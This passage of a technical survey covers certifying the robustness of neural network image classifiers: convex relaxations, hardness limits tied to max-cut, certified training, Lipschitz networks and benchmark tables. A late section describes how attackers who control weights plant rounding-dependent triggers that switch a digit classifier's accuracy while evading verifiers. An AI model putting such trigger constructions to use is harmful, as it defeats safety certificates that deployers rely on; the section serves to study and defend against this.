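The triangle describes a ReLU's output as a function of one number, z, and ignores how the network computed z. A two-input network for the larger of two numbers, which Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) analyse in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, shows what this loses. For inputs between 0 and 1, the network computes

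max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂).

The difference z = x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the triangle allows the ReLU's output y to be as large as (z + 1)/2. At x₁ = x₂ = 1, the difference is 0 and the triangle allows y = ½, which gives an upper bound of 1.5 on the network's output, compared with a true maximum of 1.

The triangle must allow y = ½ at z = 0 because that point is halfway between two points on the function's graph, z = −1 with y = 0 and z = 1 with y = 1. But the input (1, 1) is a corner of the square, so it isn't halfway between any two other permitted inputs. The convex hull of all the triples (x₁, x₂, y) therefore allows only y = 0 at that input. The hull adds the constraints y ≤ x₁ and y ≤ 1 − x₂, and the second gives x₂ + y ≤ 1, the exact bound.

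Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, describe this hull for any ReLU whose inputs lie in a box. Let ℓᵢ be the end of input i's range that makes the weighted sum smallest, and uᵢ the end that makes it largest. Choose a set I of inputs and one further input h so that the following holds. With the inputs in I at ℓᵢ and all others at uᵢ, the sum has a value s(I) that is at least 0, and moving input h to its own low end would make the sum negative. Each such choice gives a constraint:

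y ≤ Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − ℓᵢ) + s(I) · (x_h − ℓ_h)/(u_h − ℓ_h),

where Σ runs over the inputs in I. In the example, choosing I = {1} and h = 2 gives y ≤ x₁, and exchanging the two inputs gives y ≤ 1 − x₂.

The hull's advantage over the triangle can grow in proportion to the number of inputs. Suppose a ReLU receives the sum of 100 inputs, each between −1 and 1. At a corner of the input box where half of the inputs are 1 and half are −1, the sum is 0 and so is the output. The triangle allows outputs up to 50 there, while the hull allows only 0.

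A ReLU with 20 inputs can need up to 1.8 million of these constraints, but a solver doesn't have to list them all. It solves the program with a few of them, adds the constraint that the solution violates most, and repeats. Finding that constraint takes time proportional to the number of inputs. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues built a linear-programming verifier this way, along with a faster method that swaps the new constraints into the backward linear bounds.

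On a standard set of test networks, even the fast method certified more images than an exact solution of the triangle program did. In several cases, the new methods also certified more images than two verifiers that need more computation, one of which relaxes groups of neurons jointly. So a verifier can beat the 2019 limit while relaxing one neuron at a time, if it keeps track of the neuron's separate inputs.

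### Several neurons at once

Keeping track of the inputs doesn't tighten the bound for the three-input example network. The triangle program reaches its bound of 6ε at the point where all three inputs are 0 and all six ReLU outputs are ε. For the ReLU that receives x₁ − x₂, this point is halfway between two real runs. The ReLU outputs 2ε when x₁ = ε and x₂ = −ε, and 0 when the signs are reversed. The hull of a single neuron therefore has to include this point.

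Relaxing any two of the six ReLUs jointly doesn't help either, because a similar pair of runs exists for every choice of two. The right three are enough. The differences x₁ − x₂, x₂ − x₃ and x₃ − x₁ add up to 0, so the positive ones add up to half the total of the absolute values, which is at most 2ε. The joint hull of those three ReLUs therefore includes the constraint

max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂ − x₃) + max(0, x₃ − x₁) ≤ 2ε.

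The other three ReLUs have the same limit, so the bound on g falls to 4ε, which is exact. Which ReLUs are grouped matters more than how many. A group of four ReLUs that computes |x₁ − x₂| and |x₂ − x₃| leaves the bound at 6ε, because both gaps can be 2ε at the same time.

A multi-neuron relaxation derives constraints like this one from groups of ReLUs. An early method, k-ReLU, handles up to k unstable ReLUs in a layer jointly. Mao and colleagues point out that the network for max(x₁, x₂) has only one unstable ReLU, so the k-ReLU bound stays at 1.5 for every k. They therefore study a stronger version that also includes the layer's inputs.

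A verifier can also add one such constraint as a cutting plane without computing the rest of the hull. The gain can be very large, as in the fifty-copy version of the example network, or small, as on the CIFAR-10 network of Chiu and colleagues, where cuts did not remove the main source of looseness.

Semidefinite programs also fall outside the 2019 framework, because they link all the neurons through one matrix. This link let Raghunathan and colleagues certify 82% of the images on a network where the triangle program certified none.

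### What relaxations can't express

Mao and colleagues cite a 2024 theorem by Baader and colleagues, which shows that every ReLU network computing max(x₁, x₂) on the unit square has inexact triangle bounds, however many layers or neurons it has. For example, rewriting the function as (x₁ + x₂ + |x₁ − x₂|)/2 gives a triangle bound of 1.5 again. By contrast, every continuous piecewise linear function of a single input has some network that the triangle relaxation bounds exactly.

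The theorem covers relaxations that reduce each ReLU's input to one number. It doesn't cover the relaxation of Tjandraatmadja and colleagues, which is exact for the two-input network above. It also concerns only exact bounds, and an inexact bound can still certify robustness if it is on the right side of zero. Training can make triangle bounds tighter, but the theorem implies that it can't make them exact for most functions of several inputs.

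Mao and colleagues ask whether joint relaxation removes this limit. They consider the tightest relaxation that handles one layer at a time, the convex hull of everything the layer can do, and ignore the time needed to compute it. A small network defeats even this relaxation. With both inputs between −1 and 1, let

u₁ = max(0, −x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5),  u₂ = max(0, −x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5),

and let a second hidden layer compute the output |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|.

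1. The input (−1, −1) gives u = (2, 0), and the input (−1, 1) gives u = (0, 2).
2. Any convex set that contains both of these also contains their midpoint, (1, 1), where the output would be 0.
3. No input produces (1, 1). If both ReLUs are on, their outputs add up to −2x₁ − 1, which is at most 1, so the final output is at least 1. If one is off, its term alone contributes 1. The true minimum is therefore 1, but the relaxation's bound is 0.

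The constraints for the second layer involve only u and the variables after it, so they can't exclude the false point. Multiplying the output weights by 100 makes the error 100 times as large.

Relaxing both hidden layers together would give the exact answer here. But if we insert enough layers between them that pass u on unchanged, the relaxation no longer spans both. Mao and colleagues prove that this construction can make any relaxation that spans a fixed fraction of the layers inexact, even if it spans 99% of them. Only a relaxation of the entire network is always exact, and computing it means solving the original problem.

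They also show two ways around the limit. One is to rewrite the network by adding neurons, including some that carry copies of the inputs forward. This can turn any ReLU network into one that computes the same function and has exact whole-layer bounds. Joint relaxations differ in this respect from the triangle relaxation, for which Baader and colleagues proved that rewriting fails. The method isn't yet practical, because the rewritten network's bounds may be intractable to compute.

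The other way is to split the input set into convex parts whose images stay convex from layer to layer. For the network above, three parts are enough: the inputs for which the first ReLU is off, those for which the second is off, and those for which both are on. The relaxation gives a minimum of 1 on each part. Fixing the sign of every ReLU would take twice as many parts, because the network has six on-off patterns.

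Mao and colleagues find that whole-layer relaxation never needs more parts than there are on-off patterns, and they give a family of networks for which it takes exponentially less time than splitting with DeepPoly. They also state that single-neuron relaxations always need at least one part per pattern. That seems too strong, since the triangle gives the exact output range of a lone ReLU, which has two patterns, without any split. Interval bounds may not become exact with any finite number of boxes. For x₁ + max(0, x₂ − x₁) on the unit square, any box that reaches the corner (1, 1) and extends down to x₁ = p < 1 has an upper bound of at least 1 + (1 − p), which is above the true maximum of 1.

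### Bounds for graph networks

In the graph networks from the hardness proof, each edge adds |xᵢ − xⱼ| to the output. Because these networks have only one hidden layer, a whole-layer relaxation is exact for them, so computing that relaxation is NP-hard. The useful question is how close a polynomial-time bound can come to the exact value.

The triangle program gives a poor bound. It allows every input to be 0 while every ReLU output is ε, so each edge contributes 2ε and the bound is always 2ε times the number of edges, however they are arranged. The true maximum is 2ε times the size of the largest cut.

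| Graph | Edges | Largest cut | True maximum | Triangle program | Semidefinite, using the corners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 4ε | 6ε | 4.5ε |
| Square | 4 | 4 | 8ε | 8ε | 8ε |
| Pentagon | 5 | 4 | 8ε | 10ε | 9.05ε |
| Four vertices, every pair joined | 6 | 4 | 8ε | 12ε | 8ε |
| Twenty vertices, every pair joined | 190 | 100 | 200ε | 380ε | 200ε |

Every graph has a cut that contains at least half of its edges, so the triangle bound is at most twice the true maximum. The bound is close to twice the maximum in the last row, and it is exact on the square, where gradient descent usually got stuck.

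The semidefinite bound that uses the corners is much closer. Goemans and Williamson proved in 1995 that the largest cut is always at least 0.878 times this bound. They proved it by turning the semidefinite solution into a cut.

1. The solution assigns a unit vector to each vertex. An edge whose vectors are at an angle θ contributes ε(1 − cos θ) to the bound.
2. Divide the vectors into two groups with a random flat boundary through the centre. The boundary separates the two ends of the edge with probability θ/180°, so at the corresponding corner of the box, the edge contributes 2ε · θ/180° on average.
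3. The ratio of the average contribution to the edge's share of the bound is smallest at about 134°, where it is 0.878.
4. The average output over all such corners is therefore at least 0.878 times the bound, and the maximum output is at least as large as the average.

For the triangle graph, the vectors are 120° apart, so a random boundary separates each pair with probability ⅔. The average output is 3 × ⅔ × 2ε = 4ε, which equals the true maximum.

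The output of a graph network grows in proportion to ε, so the same factor applies to the certified radius, which is at least 87.8% of the true radius. With the triangle program, the guarantee is only 50%. The semidefinite program that works for any ReLU network bounds an edge's contribution by the distance between two vectors of length ε, and the same random boundary gives a factor of at least 2/π, or about 64%.

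None of these factors applies to r*. The safety level is τ minus the output, so r* can be slightly positive while the surrogate bound is negative.

### A limit on every fast bound

In 2026 it became clear that no polynomial-time method, whether or not it uses semidefinite programs, can guarantee a factor better than 0.878 on every graph unless P = NP.

The result is closely connected to the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns lists of equations such as x₁ − x₂ = 3, where each variable takes one of a fixed number of values and arithmetic wraps around as on a clock. *Hardness of Approximation* explains that the word "unique" is used because a value for one variable in an equation leaves exactly one possible value for the other. If some assignment satisfies every equation, it is easy to find, because each value tried for one variable determines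 all the variables linked to it. The conjecture states that once a few equations may fail, the problem becomes NP-hard in the following sense: with enough possible values per variable, it is NP-hard to tell lists in which 99% of the equations can hold together from lists in which at most 1% can.

In 2007, Khot, Kindler, Mossel and O'Donnell showed that the unique games conjecture would make it NP-hard to approximate the largest cut within any factor better than Goemans and Williamson's. An internal OpenAI model proved the conjecture in *The Unique Games Theorem*, dated 23 September 2026 and listed in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026). The proof converts 3-SAT formulas in polynomial time into the lists of equations that the conjecture concerns. A companion paper, *A Direct Proof of Optimal Max-Cut Hardness*, proves the result about cuts without using the conjecture, and it covers graphs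 whose edges all have equal weight, as they do in the graph networks. Aaronson (2026) notes in *The Mathocalypse* that the conjecture also makes it NP-hard to do even slightly better than a semidefinite relaxation on many other optimization problems.

A polynomial-time verifier can therefore guarantee 87.8% of the true radius on every graph network, but not 88%. With τ = 1, the true radius is 1 divided by twice the size of the largest cut. If such a verifier could guarantee 88%, bisection on the radius would estimate the largest cut to within a factor of 0.88, which is NP-hard.

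The limit applies to every polynomial-time verifier, including those that use cutting planes, joint relaxations or methods not yet invented. It doesn't apply to branch and bound, which may take exponential time. It also doesn't rule out better bounds on particular graphs. For example, adding the constraint on the three gaps makes the bound exact for the triangle graph.

Graph networks are also only one family, and the corner argument and the factor 0.878 depend on their ReLUs all pushing the output in the same direction. Froese and colleagues showed that for ReLU networks with weights of mixed signs, approximating the maximum within any factor is NP-hard, even with one hidden layer. Trained networks may be much easier to verify than either family, and these theorems don't rule out a fast verifier that certifies 99% of the true radius on every network anyone has trained.

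## Networks trained so that cheap bounds suffice

A verifier doesn't have to work well on every network if developers can train the network to suit it. Certified training does this by including a bound in the training objective. Another approach builds the network from layers that can't increase the distance between two inputs, so the correct class's lead over the other classes is itself a certificate. Both approaches usually reduce clean accuracy, the share of unaltered images that the network labels correctly.

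### Training on the bound

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network is on its training images. Let mᵢ be the right class's lead over rival i. The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, is

L = log(1 + Σ e^(−mᵢ)),

where Σ runs over the rivals. It is close to 0 when all the leads are large.

A robust network should have a small loss at the worst input in the ball, but finding that input is as hard as computing r*. Interval propagation gives a lower bound m̂ᵢ on each lead over the whole ball. The loss rises as the leads fall, so

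L_bound = log(1 + Σ e^(−m̂ᵢ))

is never below the worst loss. Gowal and colleagues trained networks on the combination

κ·L + (1 − κ)·L_bound.

They lowered κ from 1 to 0 during training and raised ε gradually from zero to its final value. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* notes that the increase in ε took hundreds of passes through the training data, because training was otherwise unstable.

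Interval bounds are loose mainly where an input reaches an output by several paths whose effects cancel, as in the earlier example with p + q and p − q. In a network without ReLUs, the bounds are exact if, for each input and output, all paths between them have the same sign. Training on L_bound penalizes paths that cancel, which makes the bounds tighter but restricts the functions the network can learn.

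### Why looser bounds can train better networks

*On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) compared five relaxations on four datasets and found that training on tighter ones generally led to lower certified accuracy, even though they give values closer to the true worst loss. None of the tighter relaxations consistently did better than intervals.

The paper's explanation is that training needs a loss that gradient steps can reduce, and tight relaxations often produce one poorly suited to this. By its account, the loss should be continuous, so that a tiny change in the weights never makes it jump, and should not be too sensitive to such changes.

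CROWN's rule for choosing a line below each ReLU produces such jumps. In the earlier example, the safety level is max(0, z) − z/4, with z between −1 and u. If u is slightly below 1, the rule picks the line 0 and the lower bound is about −0.25. If u is 1 or slightly more, it picks the line z and the bound drops to −0.75. A small change in one bias can therefore triple the apparent violation, and the gradient on either side does not reflect this jump. The interval bound is −u/4, which changes smoothly with u.

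Melis and colleagues cite another reason from *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*: training with interval bounds tightens a network's interval bounds, while training with other methods does not. The interval relaxation is loose on an arbitrary network but much less loose on networks trained with it.

If tight relaxations train poorly because the optimization fails, a better optimizer should help. Some evidence supports this. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) cites work by Balauca and colleagues that uses Gaussian smoothing of the loss to make training with tight relaxations possible.

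The better training method also depends on the radius. CROWN-IBP uses intervals for the hidden layers and a backward linear bound for the output, which gives tighter bounds than intervals alone. After careful tuning in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms*, it certified 60.94% of CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, compared with 55.99% for plain interval training. At 8/255, plain interval training certified more images, 35.35% compared with 34.41%, and CROWN-IBP needed to end its training almost entirely on interval bounds.

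### Mixing attacks with bounds

Training on L_bound alone reduces accuracy more than necessary, because it penalizes the network for violations that no input causes. An attack makes the opposite error. The loss at the input it finds, L_attack, is never above the worst loss. Most recent methods combine the two. The simplest, MTL-IBP, uses

(1 − ρ)·L_attack + ρ·L_bound,

with a weight ρ between 0 and 1.

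Suppose there is one rival, the attack reduces the lead to 1, and the interval bound on the lead is −1. Then L_attack is 0.313 and L_bound is 1.313. If the true worst lead is 0.5, the worst loss is 0.474, which ρ = 0.161 reproduces. Nobody knows the right ρ for each image, so researchers choose one value for the whole training run. De Palma used 0.004 at 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255.

SABR, a related method, computes interval bounds on a small box around an input found by an attack, instead of on the whole ball. In the three-input example with ε = 0.2, interval propagation over the whole ball bounds the output by 2.4, although the true maximum is 0.8. An attack finds (0.2, 0, −0.2). A box with a tenth of the ball's radius, shifted to stay inside the ball, is centred at (0.18, 0, −0.18) and has an interval bound of 0.84. The small box's bound is not generally valid for the whole ball, so SABR can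 use it for training but not for certification.

Two methods from 2026 add a teacher, an adversarially trained network of the same design. Melis and colleagues replace L_attack with a term that compares the new network's output on the attacked image with the teacher's output on the original. De Palma instead compares the values entering the last layer. Using the attacked image in training is essential. A network that Melis and colleagues trained only to copy the teacher on unaltered images, with no bound in the loss, reached 81.32% clean accuracy but only 0.52% under AutoAttack at 8/255.

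For networks trained on these mixed losses, fast interval or linear bounds usually certify only some images, and many of the others need branch and bound. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms*, verifying the selected MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 took 1,311 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Cutting the limit to 100 seconds reduced this to 208 hours without changing which networks had the best trade-offs. The paper recommends that researchers return to training networks for fast verification, instead of certifying a few more images through ever longer time limits.

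### Networks that can't stretch distances

A network has Lipschitz constant L in the ℓ2 distance if moving the input by a distance δ never moves the list of scores by more than L·δ. The lead over a rival is one score minus another, which is the dot product of the scores with a vector containing a 1, a −1 and zeros. That vector has length √2, so the lead changes by at most √2·L·δ. The prediction therefore can't change within a distance of

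margin / (√2·L),

where the margin is the smallest lead over any rival. If L is known, one ordinary run of the network gives both the label and the certificate. With L = 1, a lead of 0.2 certifies a radius of about 0.141, or 36/255, which is a standard radius in this line of work.

Froese and colleagues report that computing L exactly for an arbitrary network is NP-hard with one hidden layer, and that approximating it within any constant factor is NP-hard with two. Multiplying the layers' constants gives an easy upper bound, but it can be far too high. Suppose one layer doubles its first input and halves its second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the bound is 2 × 2 = 4, but the pair returns its input unchanged and has a constant of 1. For ten such pairs, the bound is over a million, while the true constant is still 1.

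The product is exact for a stack of linear layers if every layer's matrix is orthogonal, meaning that it preserves all distances, as a rotation does. *LipNeXt* describes networks of up to two billion parameters built from orthogonal matrices, with a total constant of 1.

- An ordinary gradient step would make a matrix slightly non-orthogonal. LipNeXt instead multiplies the matrix by a tiny rotation, exp(A), where A is a small antisymmetric matrix. For the smallest steps it approximates exp(A) by I + A + A²/2, and it removes the accumulated error once per pass through the data.
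- Image networks usually mix neighbouring pixels with convolutions, which replace each pixel by a weighted sum of those around it. The paper proves that a convolution on a single channel, with the edges of the image wrapped around, preserves all distances only if it shifts the image and perhaps flips its sign. LipNeXt therefore uses plain shifts.
- A ReLU is flat for negative inputs, so it loses distances that later layers can't restore. LipNeXt applies the absolute value to some of the numbers and leaves the rest alone, so the slope is always 1 or −1.

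Such a network can't enlarge its leads by scaling up its weights, so the loss determines how it balances accuracy against robustness. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), which applies Lipschitz networks to labelling every pixel of an image, adjusts this balance with a temperature that multiplies the scores inside the loss. With one rival class, a lead of 0.2 gives a loss of 0.598 at temperature 1, so training still favours a wider lead and therefore a larger certified radius. At temperature 50 the loss is below 0.0001, so training concentrates on images that the network still gets wrong.

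The same idea works for ℓ∞ balls, but with different layers. Sorting two lists never increases the ℓ∞ distance between them, and neither does taking the same weighted average of each. SortNet builds its neurons from operations of this kind. Each class score therefore changes by at most the radius within the ball, so one class's lead over another changes by at most twice the radius.

### Input-convex networks

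For some networks, the Lipschitz constant is easy to compute even though nobody fixed it in advance. A ReLU network is input-convex if its output is a convex function of its input. This is guaranteed if no weight after the first layer is negative. The three-input example network is input-convex because it adds its six ReLUs, each with weight 1.

The slope of a convex function never decreases along any line, so the steepest slope in a given direction occurs far from the origin, where the biases no longer matter. This slope equals the network's output when all biases are set to zero and the direction is the input.

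In the ℓ1 distance, which adds up the changes to all inputs, the constant is the steepest slope along any single input, up or down. With d inputs, 2d runs of the network are enough to find it, which agrees with the result of Froese and colleagues that the ℓ1 constant of an input-convex network can be computed in polynomial time. For the example network, the input (1, 0, 0) gives g = 2, and the other five runs give the same value, so the constant is 2.

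For the ℓ∞ distance, the same argument requires checking all 2^d combinations of signs. The example network has eight combinations, and its largest output over them is 4. At (0, 0, 0) with τ = 1, the safety level is 1, so the certified radius is 1/4, which is exact. But the graph networks from the hardness proof are also input-convex, and their ℓ∞ constant is twice the size of the largest cut, so no polynomial-time method can compute this constant for all of them unless P = NP.

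Convexity can also make r* itself easy to compute. If the safety level is convex, its minimum over an ℓ∞ ball is the value of a linear program. In the example, the safety level is τ − g, which is concave. So if a classifier chooses between two labels by the sign of one convex score, the positive label is easy to certify, but the negative label can be hard to certify.

### The best certified accuracy so far

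These are among the highest deterministic results, with clean accuracy beside them. The ImageNet64 row uses photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels.

| Images, distance and radius | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 2/255 | Standard network of Ladner and colleagues | about 84% | 66.04% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 2/255 | Melis and colleagues | 79.21% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | SortNet | 54.84% | 40.39% |
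| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Melis and colleagues | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet, ℓ∞ 1/255 | MTL-IBP, retuned | 39.75% | 30.67% |
| ImageNet64, ℓ∞ 1/255 | De Palma | 28.17% | 13.96% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 36/255 | *LipNeXt* | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 36/255 | *LipNeXt*, with generated images | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 36/255 | *LipNeXt* | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 1 | *LipNeXt* | 41.0% | 22.4% |

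The ℓ2 figures are higher partly because the task is easier. A corner of the ℓ∞ ball of radius 2/255 is at ℓ2 distance 0.43 from the original CIFAR-10 image, about three times the ℓ2 radius of 36/255.

Many of the ℓ∞ figures are also somewhat too high, because researchers commonly choose training settings based on results on the test images. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms* repeated its tuning on CIFAR-10 with images held out from the training set, and the results got worse for every method at 2/255 and almost always at 8/255.

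Tuning also explains some of the apparent progress. CTBench, a 2025 benchmark, retuned the main methods within one code base and raised the certified accuracy of several older ones. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms* then searched over more settings and mostly found higher clean accuracy at similar certified accuracy. For SABR at 2/255, it raised clean accuracy from the original 79.24% to 81.96% and certified accuracy from 62.84% to 64.11%.

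At 8/255 there has been little progress. Well-tuned interval training, the oldest method here, reaches 50.98% clean and 35.35% certified accuracy. The best ReLU network in the table adds less than three points of clean accuracy and half a point of certified accuracy. SortNet's certified accuracy is about five points higher, but at 2/255 it certifies only 56.94%. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have a fundamental limitation at the larger radius.

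The Lipschitz networks still improve with size and data. On CIFAR-10, enlarging LipNeXt beyond 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy, until the researchers added images from a generative model to the training data. On ImageNet, doubling the network from one to two billion parameters raised certified accuracy at radius 36/255 from 40.3% to 41.2%. The gain over earlier work is modest at this radius, since BRONet had already reached 40.7% with 86 million parameters and generated images. Randomized smoothing reaches roughly 56% at about the same radius in the comparison by Zargarbashi and colleagues, but it must run the network many times per image.

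### What the bounds cost and what robustness costs

Certified networks are less accurate than ordinary ones partly because current methods lose accuracy when training any robust network. To separate this loss from the loss caused by the bounds, we can compare the networks of Melis and colleagues with their adversarially trained teacher networks, which have the same architecture but no bound in their loss function.

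| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ 2/255 | ℓ∞ 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's clean accuracy | 88.67% | 73.55% |
| Lost when an attacker alters the images | 16.26 points | 31.56 points |
| Lost by training for certification | 4.02 points | 5.30 points |
| Left unproved by the verifier | 3.31 points | 0.85 points |
| Certified accuracy | 65.08% | 35.84% |

By this estimate, the bounds account for about 7 of the 24 points lost at 2/255 and 6 of the 38 lost at 8/255. The bounds' true share may be smaller, because the teachers' accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on their robustness.

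Training for certification lowers accuracy much more on unaltered images, by 9.46 points at 2/255 and by 19.86 points at 8/255. In the *PRBench* figures for another type of network, adversarial training lowered it by about 11 points compared with ordinary training. So for someone who rarely expects an attack, the bound can account for more of the lost accuracy than adversarial training does.

The comparison also keeps the architecture small, and adversarial training benefits greatly from larger networks and more data. In 2023, Wang, Pang and colleagues trained a large CIFAR-10 network on millions of generated images and reached about 93% clean accuracy and 71% under AutoAttack at 8/255. Attacks therefore lower that network's accuracy by about 22 points, and the best certified accuracy at the same radius is another 30 points lower. If the network's true robust accuracy is close to 71%, the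 inability to certify such networks accounts for a larger loss of accuracy than the attacks do.

There is a similar gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack for Euclidean balls, but mainly at larger radii. Wang and colleagues reached about 85% accuracy under attack at an ℓ2 radius of 128/255. LipNeXt's certified accuracy is close to that at 36/255, where it is 81.7%, but only 55.8% at 108/255.

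Enlarging the certified ℓ∞ networks may not be enough to close the gap. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms* compared networks of five, seven and nine layers at 2/255, and those it names among the best, including wide seven-layer networks, all have five or seven layers. However, the verifier had only 300 seconds per image, which may have favoured smaller networks.

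## What can still invalidate a certificate

The certificates described so far apply to functions of real numbers, but a deployed network computes with floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits, and rounds after each operation. Single precision has 24 binary digits (about seven decimal digits), and double precision has 53 (about sixteen). Because of this rounding, a proof that is correct for the real-valued function can be wrong for the deployed program.

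### Rounding and the order of addition

Rounding can make the example network unsafe on a computer that keeps two significant decimal digits and rounds halves up. With ε = 0.2 and τ = 0.8, r* is exactly 0, so the network is safe in exact arithmetic, but with no margin. At the input (0.2, 0.055, −0.2), the three gaps are 0.145, 0.255 and 0.4, which add up to 0.8. The computer rounds the first two to 0.15 and 0.26 and returns 0.81, which exceeds τ.

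The order of operations also matters. In double precision, the next number after 2⁵³ is 2⁵³ + 2, so 2⁵³ + 1 rounds back to 2⁵³. Evaluated from left to right, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. A layer may add hundreds of terms for each neuron, and software libraries and processors add them in different orders. Parallel hardware may change the order from one run to the next.

In ordinary networks these errors are usually tiny, but they matter if r* is very close to zero or if someone has chosen the weights to magnify them.

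### Attacks on verified networks

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) looked for images with r* close to zero. They used MIPVerify, a verifier based on mixed-integer programming, and attacked images that it had proved robust.

1. They darkened an image until MIPVerify still called it robust but rejected a version darker by less than one part in ten million.
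2. They used MIPVerify to find the input in the ball with the smallest lead for the right class.
3. They made random changes of at most 0.0000002 to patches of that input and kept the changes that reduced the lead in the running program, until the label changed.

The attack succeeded in 82 of 320 cases, which covered 32 images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10 on five implementations of the same network. One implementation used a faster but less accurate convolution algorithm, and the attack succeeded in 32 of its 64 cases. The attack would succeed far less often on ordinary images, because its first step picks images at the edge of provable robustness.

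CROWN's loose bounds gave it some accidental protection. It certified 29 of the 32 original digits but none of the darkened ones. Jia and Rinard had to design their own network to defeat it. That network contains a neuron whose largest possible input in exact arithmetic is zero, so only rounding error can activate it.

In 2021, Zombori and colleagues designed networks that exploit rounding errors in a verifier's optimization software. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) reports that this attack fools MIPVerify and two other verifiers, but not verifiers that rely only on bound propagation.

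The 2025 paper also describes attacks that work against verifiers of both kinds. Its networks contain a trigger whose value depends on how the machine does arithmetic. One trigger computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which is 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. Another adds 512 ones, then adds 2⁵³ and subtracts it again. The result is 512 if the machine adds from left to right, but if it starts with 2⁵³, each 1 is lost to rounding and the result is 0. The trigger switches a digit classifier between 98.11% and 0.11% accuracy.

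With a third, milder trigger, accuracy on one GPU rose from 0.11% to 98.11% when the researchers processed ten images at a time instead of one. None of the ten verifier configurations they tested detected the precision trigger or the trigger with 512 ones. The trigger with 512 ones did not activate in any of the eight environments they tried, though a permissible order of addition would activate it. A verifier that used exact arithmetic would still miss it, because the exact sum is 512, the harmless value.

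These attacks, like the backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues, require the attacker to control the weights. But they don't need a special input; they only need the network to run on the right kind of machine.

### Counterexamples that depend on the hardware

Rounding also affects counterexamples, which are supposed to be easy to check. In the 2025 verification competition, the organizers found some counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. Kaulen and colleagues therefore scored the main track twice, once strictly and once with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. More counterexamples count under the tolerance, and these can refute other tools' proofs.

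The table shows the number of incorrect results, including missing counterexamples, for the seven tools that competed in both 2025 and 2026. The benchmarks and rules changed between the two years.

| Tool | 2025, strict | 2025, tolerance of 10⁻⁶ | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
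| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |

Rounding probably explains few of these errors. SobolBox samples inputs and reports "safe" if it finds no violation. Its developer acknowledges that this is unsound. NNV has a statistical method for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees. All 19 of NNV's errors were on CIFAR-100, where the strict scoring had ranked it first.

Both scoring methods can misjudge a proof. One benchmark consisted of 50 properties that its designers had made false. Under the strict scoring, α,β-CROWN received credit for counterexamples to all 50, but NeuralSAT also received credit for 12 proofs and CORA for 18. With the tolerance, those 30 proofs counted as errors. But a tolerance can also make a correct proof count as an error. If r* is 0.0000005, the property is true, but the worst input is still accepted as a counterexample. PyRAT's two errors could be either false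 proofs or correct proofs that were wrongly rejected.

For 2026, Ladner and colleagues ran every counterexample in a fixed software environment and required its input to obey the stated limits exactly. If the output violated the property only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool that found it kept its points, but the counterexample could not refute another tool's proof. Vibecheck, the verifier written with Claude Code, had no incorrect results, while a newcomer, Agate, had 955, partly because a last-minute bug corrupted its counterexamples.

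### Allowing for rounding error

A verifier can account for rounding by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. For 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, it places the first sum between 2⁵³ and 2⁵³ + 2, and the result between 0 and 2, a range that covers both possible answers.

This outward rounding makes bounds slightly looser, but its main limitation is assuming a particular order and precision. In the sum with 512 ones, adding from left to right is exact at every step, so the computed range contains only 512. *No Soundness in the Real World* proves that interval bounds are sound for a deployed program if they follow its exact order, precision and rounding rules. This guarantee does not apply if the order is unknown. The paper conjectures that finding the order with the lowest result is NP-hard.

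If rounding provably changes the safety level by at most δ, a certificate must show that r* is at least δ instead of 0. The same allowance works for Lipschitz certificates, which *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses. Suppose L = 1, the lead is 0.2 and each computed score is within 0.0001 of its exact value. The lead can then be off by 0.0002 at the original input and by another 0.0002 at the altered one, so we subtract 0.0004 from the lead. This reduces the certified radius only from 0.1414 to 0.1411.

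Leaving a margin for numerical error doesn't give a guarantee unless the error has a proven limit. Jia and Rinard warn against verifying a network at ε = 0.1 and claiming robustness only at 0.09999, because an unsound verifier's error can be much larger than that margin. They also considered solvers that use exact fractions, but expected them to be too slow. Such solvers' results would also apply only to networks that run in exact arithmetic, which no deep-learning library they knew of provided.

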